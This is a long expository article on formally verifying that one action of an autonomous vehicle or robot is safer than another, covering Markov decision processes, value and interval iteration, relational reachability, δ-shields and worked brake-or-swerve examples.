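# Proving that one action is safer than another in autonomous decision-making

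## What does it mean to prove that one action is safer than another?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every behaviour the model allows. Hardware and software engineers have used it for decades, and researchers now also apply it to autonomous systems such as driverless cars, drones and mobile robots, which make decisions without a human at the controls. Most of that work concerns whether a system is safe. A less studied question is whether anyone can prove that one of two actions the system could take next is safer than the other.

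The question arises because an autonomous system does not always have a safe option. A car that meets an obstacle at speed may be able to brake or swerve, but it might crash either way, and it still has to act.

### Models and proofs

A road test or a simulation samples some of the things that can happen, while a proof covers everything that can happen in the engineers' model. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between that model and the world the "reality gap", and no proof can eliminate it.

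Model checking and theorem proving are the two main ways to get such a proof. In model checking, a program checks the property in every state of the model. The engineer writes the model and the property, and the rest is automatic, so the method is fairly easy to use. But every extra car, pedestrian or sensor multiplies the number of states, and eventually there are too many to search. This problem is usually called state space explosion.

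In theorem proving, a person and a program together build a chain of logical steps from the assumptions to the property, and the computer checks each step. Such a proof can cover infinitely many states, much as algebra can establish a fact about all numbers without trying each one, so it suits quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. Luckcuck gives the example of a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover keeps clear of fixed and moving obstacles. The software carried out 85% of the steps in that proof by itself. But theorem proving is harder to learn, and its results are harder to explain to people without a mathematical background.

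To reason about a 2% chance of a crash, an engineer needs a probabilistic model, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate it with a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square the robot can choose to go east or southeast, but chance determines where it ends up. If it chooses east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

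A policy is a rule that picks the action in each situation (many verification papers call it a "scheduler" or "strategy"). It may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may choose randomly. In an MDP, the probability of an event such as a crash depends on what the robot chooses, so it is definite only once a policy is fixed.

A bad state is a situation the system should never enter, such as a collision. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which bad states count. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching a bad state within the horizon after taking that action and then following a given policy, called the follow-up policy.

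Probabilistic model checkers compute such numbers. For the grid robot, a typical property is that under every policy the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) lists PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as mature general-purpose tools. Its example applications include airbag designs and mobile robots in offices and care homes.

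### Absolute and relative safety

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, defines safety in the standard way: "something bad never happens". When outcomes depend on chance, "never" is often impossible to guarantee, so a designer limits the probability of the bad event instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driverless taxi whose probability of collision must not exceed 0.5%. Both are claims of absolute safety because they measure an action or system against a fixed standard. A claim of relative safety compares one available action with another, without establishing whether either is safe outright.

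Jansen and colleagues explain why one might settle for proving that an action is safer than the alternatives. Every state is either safe or unsafe when outcomes are certain, but when they depend on chance, there are states in which every action carries a large risk and one is still safer than the rest. A fixed limit on risk doesn't help choose an action in those states. If the limit is 0.5% and the safest action carries a risk of 2%, the limit rules out every action. Jansen and colleagues instead propose a shield, a component that blocks actions much riskier than the safest one available.

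Cars can get into states where a collision is unavoidable. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of whether driving software reacts to sudden hazards, places an object in a car's path. With half a second of warning, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22% of the cases in one data set and 28% in another. With longer warning, there were no such cases. Researchers constructed these hazards, so the percentages do not measure how often drivers meet them on real roads. The calculation also considers only braking along the car's original path, so steering might have prevented some of these collisions.

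There is some evidence that the choice between imperfect actions can matter a good deal. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations of a car at a T-junction, with varying speed, time left before impact and road grip. Evasive steering avoided the collision 81% of the time and reduced the mean impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. These results are averages over simulated cases at one kind of junction, so they don't prove that steering is safer in a particular case, where the car may do better to brake.

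In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) defines "safe" and "less risky" separately. A trajectory (a planned path together with its speeds) is safe if its risk stays within a threshold for every rule the car has to respect. One trajectory is strictly less risky than another under a given rule if the other's risk is higher and exceeds the threshold. Wongpiromsarn then proves that whenever a safe trajectory exists, the safe trajectories are exactly the ones that no other trajectory beats. The comparison therefore adds something to the definition of safety only when no safe trajectory exists.

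That result depends on how the definitions treat small risks. Every risk below the threshold counts as zero, so two trajectories below it tie even if one is ten times as risky as the other. Identifying the safer of two acceptable actions requires a definition without the threshold.

### Four meanings of "safer"

In the simplest sense, one action is safer than another if it avoids every bad state no matter what happens next in the model, while the other can lead to one. This is the strongest kind of comparison, and it requires no numbers. But if both actions can lead to a bad state, neither is safer in this sense, and the engineer needs a finer comparison.

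A second meaning of "safer" is a lower probability of reaching a bad state. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) studies relational properties, which relate two probabilities, while an ordinary property concerns one. For example, a relational property might be that the probability of reaching a target from one state is at least twice the probability from another, whatever the policy. If the target is a crash and the two states are those just after two different actions, proving this property shows that one action carries at most half the risk of the other.

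A third meaning is that the safer action leads to less severe crashes. Arab and colleagues sort losses into classes from least to most severe, and separate reversible ones, such as a minor traffic violation, from irreversible ones, such as an injury. Impact speed is a natural measure of severity because harm rises steeply with it. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of pedestrian collisions in Toronto, cites a meta-analysis that puts a pedestrian's risk of death at 5% for an impact at 30 km/h. It also quotes survival rates of 90% at 30 km/h and less than 20% at 50 km/h, which imply death risks of 10% and more than 80%. The two estimates for 30 km/h differ by a factor of two, so any estimate of deaths based on impact speed is subject to that uncertainty.

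Many engineers define risk as a single number that combines the probability of a failure with its severity. Farrell and colleagues multiply the two. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) also bases risk on both, and allows a different severity for each way two vehicles can collide. This definition is broader than the probability of a bad state, and a comparison between two actions can give a different result depending on which definition the engineer uses.

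The fourth meaning is that one action breaks a less serious rule than the other. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules. Each rule has a score for how badly an outcome violates it. For the rule against harming people, for example, the score can be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule that it violates less.

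In Censi and colleagues' main example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle, and the only way around it crosses a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses. If crossing would mean hitting an oncoming vehicle, and the rulebook's top rule is to avoid at-fault collisions, the car hits the obstacle instead. Censi and colleagues do not exclude any outcome as infeasible, because sometimes all of them are terrible and the car must still "choose the least catastrophic option". They also let some pairs of rules go unranked. Two outcomes can then be incomparable, so the rulebook may not determine which is safer.

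### When the meanings disagree

Suppose action A has a 1% chance of a crash at 60 km/h and action B has a 3% chance of a crash at 10 km/h. Neither avoids all bad states, so we can't use the first meaning to rank them. A is a third as likely to cause a crash, but a crash under B would be much less severe, so which action is safer depends on whether we compare probability or severity.

Multiplying the probability of a crash by its impact speed favours B. If a run without a crash counts as an impact at zero, the average impact speed is 0.6 km/h for A and 0.3 km/h for B. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and the average squared speed is 36 for A and 3 for B, so the difference in average energy is a factor of twelve rather than two. If the crash is with a pedestrian, the survival rates quoted in the Toronto study also favour B. Assuming only that faster impacts are deadlier, the probability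 of killing the pedestrian is at least 0.8% for A (1% × 80%) and at most 0.3% for B (3% × 10%).

Ranking the rules could overturn all of this. Suppose A could hit only a parked van and B could hit only a cyclist, and the top rule is to avoid hitting people outside the car. A never breaks that rule and B sometimes does, so A ranks higher under the rulebook despite the speed.

Is there a way to compare A and B without first agreeing how much worse 60 km/h is than 10 km/h? Sometimes there is. One action stochastically dominates another, in the sense of being safer, if its chance of exceeding every severity level is lower or equal, and strictly lower for at least one level. Whenever this holds, the dominating action has an average harm no greater than the other's on every scale of harm that never falls as severity rises. People who disagree about the scale can then still agree on the verdict.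 For A and B the comparison looks like this:

| Severity level | Chance that A exceeds it | Chance that B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h (any crash at all) | 1% | 3% |
| 5 km/h | 1% | 3% |
| 10 km/h | 1% | 0% |
| 30 km/h | 1% | 0% |
| 60 km/h | 0% | 0% |

B does worse at the low levels and A does worse from 10 km/h up, so neither dominates. If B's crash had a probability of 1% or less, B would dominate without any argument about scales.

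The direction of the definition is easy to get backwards. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), a paper on training language models to avoid harmful output, gives the textbook form, in which X dominates Y if, for every value r, the probability that X is at most r is no greater than the probability that Y is at most r. The dominating quantity therefore tends to be larger. Larger is better for a reward, but for a cost such as impact speed, the action that dominates in the textbook sense is the more dangerous one.

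A more ordinary case from Wongpiromsarn has the same structure as A and B, whose large gap in speed may look contrived. A car is travelling at 15 m/s with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that someone steps out and the car hits them. If it slows gently, some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross, and the chance of a collision rises to 1%, at about 13 m/s. Keeping speed has the lower average squared impact speed, 0.225 against 1.75, because its crash is rarer, though harder. Slowing has the lower worst-case squared impact speed, 175 against 225. Neither action dominates, and which one counts as less risky depends on the measure.

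Two other manoeuvres in the example, a hard stop and a shift of one metre sideways, avoid the collision altogether, but they hold up traffic or leave the lane. Wongpiromsarn concludes that there is no "universally best" trajectory. The probabilities are illustrative, but the conclusion does not depend on their accuracy. It requires only that two reasonable measures rank the same pair of actions in opposite orders.

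### Brake or swerve

Choosing a single definition of "safer" may not settle which of two actions is safer, because what happens after each action also depends on later choices.

A car facing an obstacle can brake or swerve. The bad state is a crash, and "safer" means a lower probability of one. Braking has a crash risk of 0.02. Swerving ends safely with probability 0.9 and puts the car on the shoulder of the road with probability 0.1. From the shoulder, the car can either stop, with a crash risk of 0.05, or rejoin traffic, with a crash risk of 0.50.

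If the car will stop once it is on the shoulder, swerving has a risk of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, a quarter of the risk of braking. If the car will rejoin, swerving has a risk of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, two and a half times the risk of braking. The obstacle, the road and the swerve are the same in both calculations.

A policy may also choose at random, or an engineer may simply not know which way the car's software will go. Let q be the probability that the car rejoins once it is on the shoulder. The risk of swerving is then

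0.1 × (0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q) = 0.005 + 0.045q,

which equals 0.02 when q is one third. Below one third swerving is safer, and above it braking is.

So a claim that swerving is safer has to include a follow-up policy, and researchers choose that policy in different ways. Jansen and colleagues define the risk of an action as the lowest probability of a bad state that any follow-up policy can achieve. By that definition swerving is safer, with a risk of 0.005 against 0.02. This is correct about what the car could do, but it is a poor guide to what will happen if the software that takes over on the shoulder is designed for another goal, such as arriving on time, and tends to rejoin the road.

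The opposite approach requires the comparison to hold for every policy, as in the sample property from Gerlach and colleagues. This is much harder to satisfy. A policy with memory can behave well after one action and badly after the other, so requiring the same policy for both does not make the comparison any fairer. In effect, the worst that can follow the supposedly safer action has to be better than the best that can follow the other. In the example, neither action is safer in this sense, because swerving can turn out better or worse than braking.

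A middle option is to rule out some follow-up policies and prove the claim for all the rest. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a rule of this type in a search where "safe" means that losses stay within a limit. The rule discards an action only if the other action is better at every continuation value (the value of what comes next) that a safe policy could attain. For the car, an engineer might guarantee that the software rejoins at most one time in five. The risk of swerving then lies between 0.005 and 0.014, and swerving is safer than braking whatever the software does within that guarantee. This form of proof seems the most useful in practice, because an engineer can often constrain a later decision without knowing exactly what it will be.

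### The form of a claim

Farrell and colleagues describe a pattern in many formal specifications, where the system assumes that certain properties hold and in turn guarantees others. A proof that one action is safer than another fits this pattern, and its statement has five parts.

- The model: here, an MDP with the two actions, the shoulder, the second choice and the probabilities above.
- The assumptions under which the model fits the situation. The obstacle is where the sensors place it, the car has no third action, and the probabilities are right (a small error in them can matter, if two risks lie close together).
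- The meaning of "safer": a lower probability of a crash. Under a different meaning the verdict could change, for instance if a failed swerve led to a much faster impact than a failed stop.
- The follow-up policy, or the set of policies that the claim covers: the car rejoins with a probability below one third.
- The horizon: two steps, one for the first action and one for the choice on the shoulder. If the engineer counts only the first step, and a failed stop hits the obstacle within it, braking keeps its risk of 0.02 while swerving has a risk of zero, because a car on the shoulder has not yet crashed. Swerving would then come out safer even for a car that always rejoins.

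## How are the risks of two actions computed and compared?

In the brake-or-swerve example, a single multiplication gives the risk of swerving. Larger models have thousands of states, and the risk in one state depends on the risk in others. Because these models often contain loops, the risks in two states may depend on each other. A probabilistic model checker therefore sets up one equation per state and solves all the equations together.

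### One equation per state

Let m(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state s that any policy can achieve. If s is itself bad, m(s) is 1. If some policy is certain to avoid every bad state from s, m(s) is 0. In every other state,

m(s) = minimum over actions a of [ Σ P(s, a, s′) × m(s′) ],

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The highest probability, M(s), obeys the same equation with a maximum in place of the minimum. It is 0 only in states from which no policy can reach a bad state.

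Comparing actions requires the sum in brackets, which is the risk of taking action a in state s if the car then follows the safest possible policy. Replacing m with M gives the risk if the car then follows the most dangerous policy.

Most tools solve these equations by value iteration. The program starts with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, works out the right-hand side for every state, puts the results back into the equations and repeats. After k rounds, each number is the lowest or highest probability of reaching a bad state within k steps. For the car, the rounds go like this:

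| Round | Shoulder, lowest | Shoulder, highest | Braking | Swerving, lowest | Swerving, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Swerving appears to have no risk after one round because a crash from the shoulder takes two steps. The third round doesn't change the computed risks, so they are exact.

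*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows the same calculation in a working tool, Storm. The example is a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. At one point in a small version of the game, a player may pick either of two fruits. Assuming perfect play from then on, Storm computes a winning probability of 19/24 (0.79) after one choice and 20/27 (0.74) after the other, so the best policy is to make the first choice.

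### Linear programming

The equations also have an exact solution by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. To get the highest risks, the program gives each state a variable x and makes the sum of the variables as small as possible, while requiring that no state's variable be lower than the value of any of its actions. For the car, the constraints are

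x(shoulder) ≥ 0.05 and x(shoulder) ≥ 0.50,

x(road) ≥ 0.02 and x(road) ≥ 0.1 × x(shoulder).

The smallest values that satisfy the inequalities are 0.50 for the shoulder and 0.05 for the road. For the lowest risks, the inequalities are reversed and the program maximizes the sum, which gives 0.05 for the shoulder and 0.005 for the road.

Another option is policy iteration, which starts from some policy, calculates the risk in every state under that policy, changes any action that has a better alternative, and stops when no change helps. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) points out that both methods give exact probabilities if the computer works in exact arithmetic instead of rounded decimals. An engineer can then use the results in a certificate of correctness or pass them to a theorem prover.

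But exact methods tend to be slower, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that tools mostly use value iteration because it scales better to large models. Volk and colleagues timed value iteration at 0.015 seconds and policy iteration at 0.24 seconds on the full board game, which has about 22,500 states.

### How value iteration can get the order wrong

Value iteration reached the exact answer for the car because the model has no loops. In a model with loops, the values can keep rising slightly forever, so the program needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when no value changes by more than a small tolerance, such as one millionth, between rounds.

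When value iteration changes a probability only slightly in one round, the remaining error can still be much larger than that change. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP where the correct probability is 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both tools returned 0.7248. A tolerance of one in a hundred million gave 0.7497, still with no guarantee about the size of the error.

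An error like that can reverse a comparison. Suppose a car can brake, with a crash risk of 0.02, or pull over and wait for help. In each tenth of a second of waiting, another vehicle hits it with probability 0.0000025, help arrives with probability 0.0000975, and otherwise nothing changes. The wait ends in a crash with probability 0.0000025 / 0.0001 = 0.025, so braking is safer. Value iteration adds 0.0000025 to the risk of waiting in the first round and slightly less in each later round. After about 9,200 rounds, the increase drops below 0.000001 and the program stops with a risk of 0.015, which makes waiting seem safer than braking.

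Value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so the figure of 0.015 proves that waiting has a risk of at least 0.015. It can't prove that waiting is safer than another action, because that requires an upper bound on the risk of waiting.

### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration supplies the upper bound by running the calculation twice, once from 0 and once from 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the true value lies between the two results after every round, so the program can stop at any time and still have a valid interval. If one action's whole interval lies below another's, this proves that the first action is safer.

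For the waiting car, the interval after 9,200 rounds runs from about 0.015 to 0.41. That includes braking's risk of 0.02, so either action could still be the safer one. After about 16,100 rounds the lower bound passes 0.02, which proves that waiting is riskier, even though its risk could still be as high as 0.22. Computing that risk to within one in a million would take about 131,000 rounds, roughly eight times as many. It therefore makes sense to stop as soon as the intervals separate, and to continue only for actions whose intervals overlap.

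Interval iteration can be slow, and it needed about 300,000 rounds in Quatmann and Katoen's example. Their method gets tighter bounds by using the runs that have already ended. For each undecided state, it calculates what share of the runs that end within k steps end in the target. The lowest and highest of these shares bound the share of the remaining runs that will end in the target. The waiting car has one undecided state, and 2.5% of the runs that end in the first step end in a crash. The lowest and highest shares are therefore both 0.025, and the method finds the exact answer after one round. Most models are not this simple, and the average speed-up in their experiments was about 20%.

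*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) runs ordinary value iteration, uses the result to guess an upper bound, and then proves the guess correct. A guess is a valid upper bound if another round of value iteration raises none of its values.

This check can sometimes settle a comparison directly. To test whether waiting is safer than braking, we can guess that the risk of waiting is at most 0.02. One round turns 0.02 into 0.0000025 + 0.9999 × 0.02 = 0.0200005, which is higher, so the guess fails. If the chance of a hit in each step were 0.0000015, with help correspondingly more likely, the round would give 0.0199995. That is lower than 0.02, so it would prove that waiting is safer than braking, and nobody would need to calculate the risk of waiting.

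Guaranteed bounds need not take much longer to compute. On the board game, Volk and colleagues timed optimistic value iteration at 0.018 seconds, 0.003 seconds more than ordinary value iteration. One small model can't show that the difference is always this small, but there seems little reason to compare actions using numbers without a guarantee.

Several complications remain:

- **Loops that a policy can stay in forever.** Suppose a car can wait at a junction for as long as it likes, and waiting always leads back to the same state. When the program calculates the highest risk, the upper bound for that state starts at 1, and waiting keeps it at 1 in every round. Quatmann and Katoen describe the standard remedy, which is to merge all the states in such a loop into one and keep only the actions that lead out of it.
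- **Rounding.** Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, which can push a bound slightly past the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses this with an implementation that comes with a computer-checked proof.
- **Uncertain probabilities.** *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adapts interval iteration to models that give only a range for each probability. In every round, the algorithm picks the values within the ranges that are worst for the property.
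- **Ties.** If two actions have exactly the same risk, their intervals shrink around the same number and never separate. Proving a tie generally takes exact arithmetic.

### The comparison as a single property

So far, the model checker has calculated two risks and someone has compared them afterwards. Gerlach and colleagues put the comparison into the property itself. Their relational reachability problem asks whether policies exist for which

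q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₘpₘ ≥ q.

Each p is the probability of reaching some set of target states from some starting state under one of the policies. The coefficients and the bound q are fixed numbers, and the coefficients may be negative. The sign ≥ can be replaced by >, "equal to within ε", or "different by more than ε".

To compare two actions, an engineer can add two starting states to the model, one where the only action is to swerve and one where the only action is to brake. Let p(swerve) and p(brake) be the probabilities of a crash from each. The claim that swerving is safer under every policy is false if there is a policy for which

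p(swerve) − p(brake) ≥ 0,

and proved if there is none. The same form can also express a margin (q = −0.01 tests whether swerving is safer by more than 0.01) or severity. For severity, the engineer uses separate targets for slow and fast crashes and gives the fast ones a larger coefficient.

The algorithm of Gerlach and colleagues has four steps:

1. **Split the property by starting state and policy.** Here there are two combinations, one for each starting state. A policy with memory can take account of where the run began, so the algorithm can look for a separate policy for each.
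2. **Unfold the targets.** The algorithm extends each state with a record of which target sets the run has already visited. This matters if, say, a car can hit a cone and then a barrier, and each should count once. In the example there is one target and the run ends there, so the record adds almost nothing.
3. **Turn probabilities into expected rewards.** A run earns the coefficient of a target when it first reaches it, so a crash earns +1 after swerving and −1 after braking. The expected reward then equals the probability times its coefficient. The algorithm finds the largest expected reward for each combination, which is 0.05 for swerving (the car rejoins traffic) and −0.02 for braking.
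4. **Add the results and compare the sum with the bound.** The sum is 0.03, which is at least 0, so a counterexample exists. Swerving is not safer under every policy.

The opposite claim, that braking is safer under every policy, also fails. The algorithm maximises p(brake) − p(swerve) and gets 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, which is greater than zero. The counterexample is a policy under which the car swerves and then stops on the shoulder.

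If the algorithm uses approximate rewards, it needs guaranteed bounds on them for its verdict to be sound. When those bounds fall on both sides of q, the verdict is "inconclusive".

### What memory does to "every policy"

Because of the first step, a claim about every policy compares the worst that can follow one action with the best that can follow the other.

Memory makes no difference in the original example because only swerving leads to the shoulder. Suppose instead that both actions can put the car there, swerving with probability 0.1 and braking with probability 0.2, and that both are otherwise safe. If the car behaves the same way on the shoulder however it got there, swerving has half the risk of braking, whatever that behaviour is. But a policy with memory could rejoin traffic after swerving, for an overall risk of 0.05, and stay stopped after braking, for an overall risk of 0.01.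 Swerving would then be five times as risky as braking, so the claim fails.

Experiments by Gerlach and colleagues suggest that this happens often. In seven small robot mazes, they tested whether one starting position gives at least as good a chance of reaching a target as another, whatever the robot does. The claim held in four mazes for memoryless deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. It held in none of the mazes when policies could use memory and chance.

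A policy this perverse is a reasonable worry only if the software reacts to something that the model's states don't record, such as a timer that started with the manoeuvre. A proof for memoryless policies does not cover that case. If the states record everything the software reacts to, the software can't treat two arrivals on the shoulder differently, and a memoryless comparison is enough.

Other ways of choosing the follow-up policy are less demanding. In the original example, they give these verdicts:

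| Follow-up policy | Risk of swerving | Risk of braking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best after each action | 0.005 | 0.02 | Swerving is safer |
| The worst after each action | 0.05 | 0.02 | Braking is safer |
| Fixed: the car rejoins one time in five | 0.014 | 0.02 | Swerving is safer |
| Fixed: the car rejoins half the time | 0.0275 | 0.02 | Braking is safer |
| Any policy | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.02 | Neither is safer under every policy |

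Comparing the best policy after swerving with the best policy after braking takes two ordinary model-checking queries. Swerving is safer in this sense if some policy after swerving has a lower risk than every policy after braking. This property falls outside the class that Gerlach and colleagues study, which doesn't allow "some" and "every" in the same property.

The best-case probability of achieving a goal can be much higher than the probability under a policy designed for another goal. In the board game of Volk and colleagues, the policy that is best for winning collects all the cherries with probability 0.77, while a policy designed to collect cherries does so with probability 0.91.

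### How hard is the comparison?

For two actions and one kind of crash that ends the run, the algorithm takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Gerlach and colleagues prove the same when the number of different target sets is limited, when runs end at their targets, or when each probability has its own policy.

Without any of these restrictions, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PSPACE-hard problems. The difficulty comes from recording which target sets have been visited, because each additional set can double the number of states.

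Restricting the policies can make the problem harder. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any policy makes the two actions equally risky. This is easy to answer if policies can choose at random, because a policy can mix its best and worst behaviour to get any risk in between. In the example, the risks are equal if the car rejoins one time in three. A memoryless deterministic policy must either always stop or always rejoin, and neither makes the risks equal. Gerlach and colleagues prove that the equality question is NP-complete for these policies, so in larger models the only general approach may be to search a huge number of combinations.

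The proof uses the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. In the MDP built for the proof, each move along a route succeeds with probability one half, so the probability of completing the route depends on how many points it visits. Only a route through all the points has the required probability. The paper shows that deciding which action is safer, when both must use the same memoryless deterministic policy, is in NP, but it does not give a polynomial-time algorithm.

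### Benchmarks

A hyperproperty is a claim that relates several runs, or the probabilities of several sets of runs. Logics for probabilistic hyperproperties can express far more than a comparison of two risks, but no algorithm can decide every formula of these logics for MDPs. Comparing reachability probabilities is easier because, once the policies are fixed, the model checker can calculate each probability separately.

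Gerlach and colleagues compared their program with HyperProb and HyperPAYNT, two solvers for more general hyperproperties, on a laptop with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Problem | States | Gerlach and colleagues | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin from 20 biased bits | 383 | under 1 s | over 1 hour | under 1 s |
| Fair coin from 200 biased bits | 39,803 | 3 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
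| Fair coin from 500 biased bits | 249,503 | about 22 min | out of memory | over 1 hour |
| Robot and janitor, 100 × 100 grid | 994,803 | 6 s | not supported | over 1 hour |
| Robot and janitor, 200 × 200 grid | 7,979,603 | 48 s | not supported | over 1 hour |

The robot problem is the closest to a safety comparison. A robot follows a fixed route across a grid, and a moving janitor may block it. The property is that the robot's chance of arriving is almost the same whatever the janitor does. This holds if the janitor starts in the far corner but fails if the janitor starts one square below, because the janitor can always stop the robot from there.

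The other two solvers consider only memoryless deterministic policies, which is in general a different problem, but both problems have the same answer for the models in the table, so the comparison is fair. The number of states doesn't reliably predict the time needed. The largest coin model in the table has far fewer states than either robot model but takes much longer, because it contains many loops and the gap between the bounds closes slowly.

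### Several comparisons at once

The 2025 algorithm handles one inequality at a time. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several inequalities that must all hold under the same policies, and to events that recur forever. One example in the paper is a ring of processes that pass a token around. If one process breaks and keeps the token, the ring still meets the usual requirement that a single token eventually remains, but it violates the relational requirement that neighbouring processes have the same probability of holding the token infinitely often.

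For comparing actions, the most useful addition is probably the ability to combine inequalities, because it lets an engineer prove a claim under an assumption about the follow-up policy. Take the earlier guarantee that the car rejoins traffic at most one time in five. It limits the probability of swerving and then rejoining to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A counterexample to "swerving is safer" would be a policy that satisfies both

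p(swerve, then rejoin) ≤ 0.02 and p(swerve) − p(brake) ≥ 0.

The first condition keeps the difference at or below −0.006, so the second cannot also hold and no counterexample exists. If the software guaranteed only that it rejoins at most half the time, the difference could reach 0.0075 and the proof would fail.

The extended problem is still PSPACE-hard in general, and it can still be solved in polynomial time if the number of target sets is fixed. However, if a condition requires two probabilities to differ by more than some margin, in either direction, the problem can be NP-complete even with a single target set. A safety claim specifies which risk should be lower, so it does not need such a condition.

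## If every step is judged by comparison, is the whole journey safe?

A model checker can rank the actions a car could take next. On a journey, the car chooses thousands of times, so its designers need a rule for which actions it may take. Requiring the safest action would often keep the car from moving, so most designs also permit somewhat riskier ones. But passengers care about the risk of the whole trip, and a rule that compares actions one step at a time doesn't limit that.

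### The δ-shield

Jansen and colleagues designed their shield for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error and tries plenty of dangerous actions along the way. An engineer chooses a number δ between 0 and 1. In each state, the shield keeps an action available if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

and blocks it otherwise. Both risks assume that the car behaves as safely as possible afterwards. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

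In the brake-or-swerve example, swerving is the safest action, with a risk of 0.005, while braking has a risk of 0.02. Braking stays available if δ × 0.02 ≤ 0.005, which means δ is at most 0.25. On the shoulder, stopping has a risk of 0.05 and rejoining traffic has a risk of 0.50, so rejoining stays available only if δ is at most 0.1. A shield with δ = 0.2 would let the car brake or swerve but make it stop if it reached the shoulder.

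The safest action always passes the test, so the shield always leaves the car at least one action. The shield also does not change the lowest risk the car can achieve from any state, so a program can compute the shield for each state separately. Engineers can also change δ during a run. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield when the software stops making progress and tightening it again afterwards.

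### Ratio or difference?

Comparing risks by their ratio works well for rare events. If the safest action has a one-in-a-million risk and another has a one-in-a-thousand risk, the ratio is 0.001, and almost any δ blocks the second action. This is a problem when the safest action has no risk, because every δ above 0 then blocks every action that carries any risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested the δ-shield on four models in which a careful agent could avoid the bad states entirely. In all four, the shield allowed no risky choice, whatever the value of δ.

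An alternative is to allow any action whose risk exceeds the lowest risk by no more than a fixed margin. This works even when the safest action has zero risk, but one margin rarely suits every state. A margin of 0.02 lets the car brake in the example, but it would also let the car take a 1% risk when a one-in-a-million option was available.

A third version compares the probabilities of staying safe. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, allows an action with risk r, when the safest action has risk m, if

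1 − r ≥ λ × (1 − m).

Here λ takes the place of δ, and a higher value is again stricter. Rearranging gives r − m ≤ (1 − λ)(1 − m), so when m is small, the allowed difference is close to 1 − λ. The table compares the three measures on the same pairs of actions.

| Safest action | Other action | Ratio of risks | Difference | Ratio of safety probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, 0.005 | Brake, 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.985 |
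| Stop, 0.05 | Rejoin, 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.526 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Swerving is only four times safer than braking, yet the last measure puts them further apart than two actions where one is a thousand times as risky as the other. Setting λ = 0.9 permits a 10% chance of a crash even when a risk-free action is available. For systems meant to crash very rarely, the measure barely distinguishes between actions unless λ is extremely close to 1.

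### PAC-MAN and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues first reported their experiments in 2018. In one, software learned to play the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. The bad state was being caught. A full model of the largest maze has about 10^50 states because it records which dots the player has eaten. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the safety model leaves them out and has about 10^12 states.

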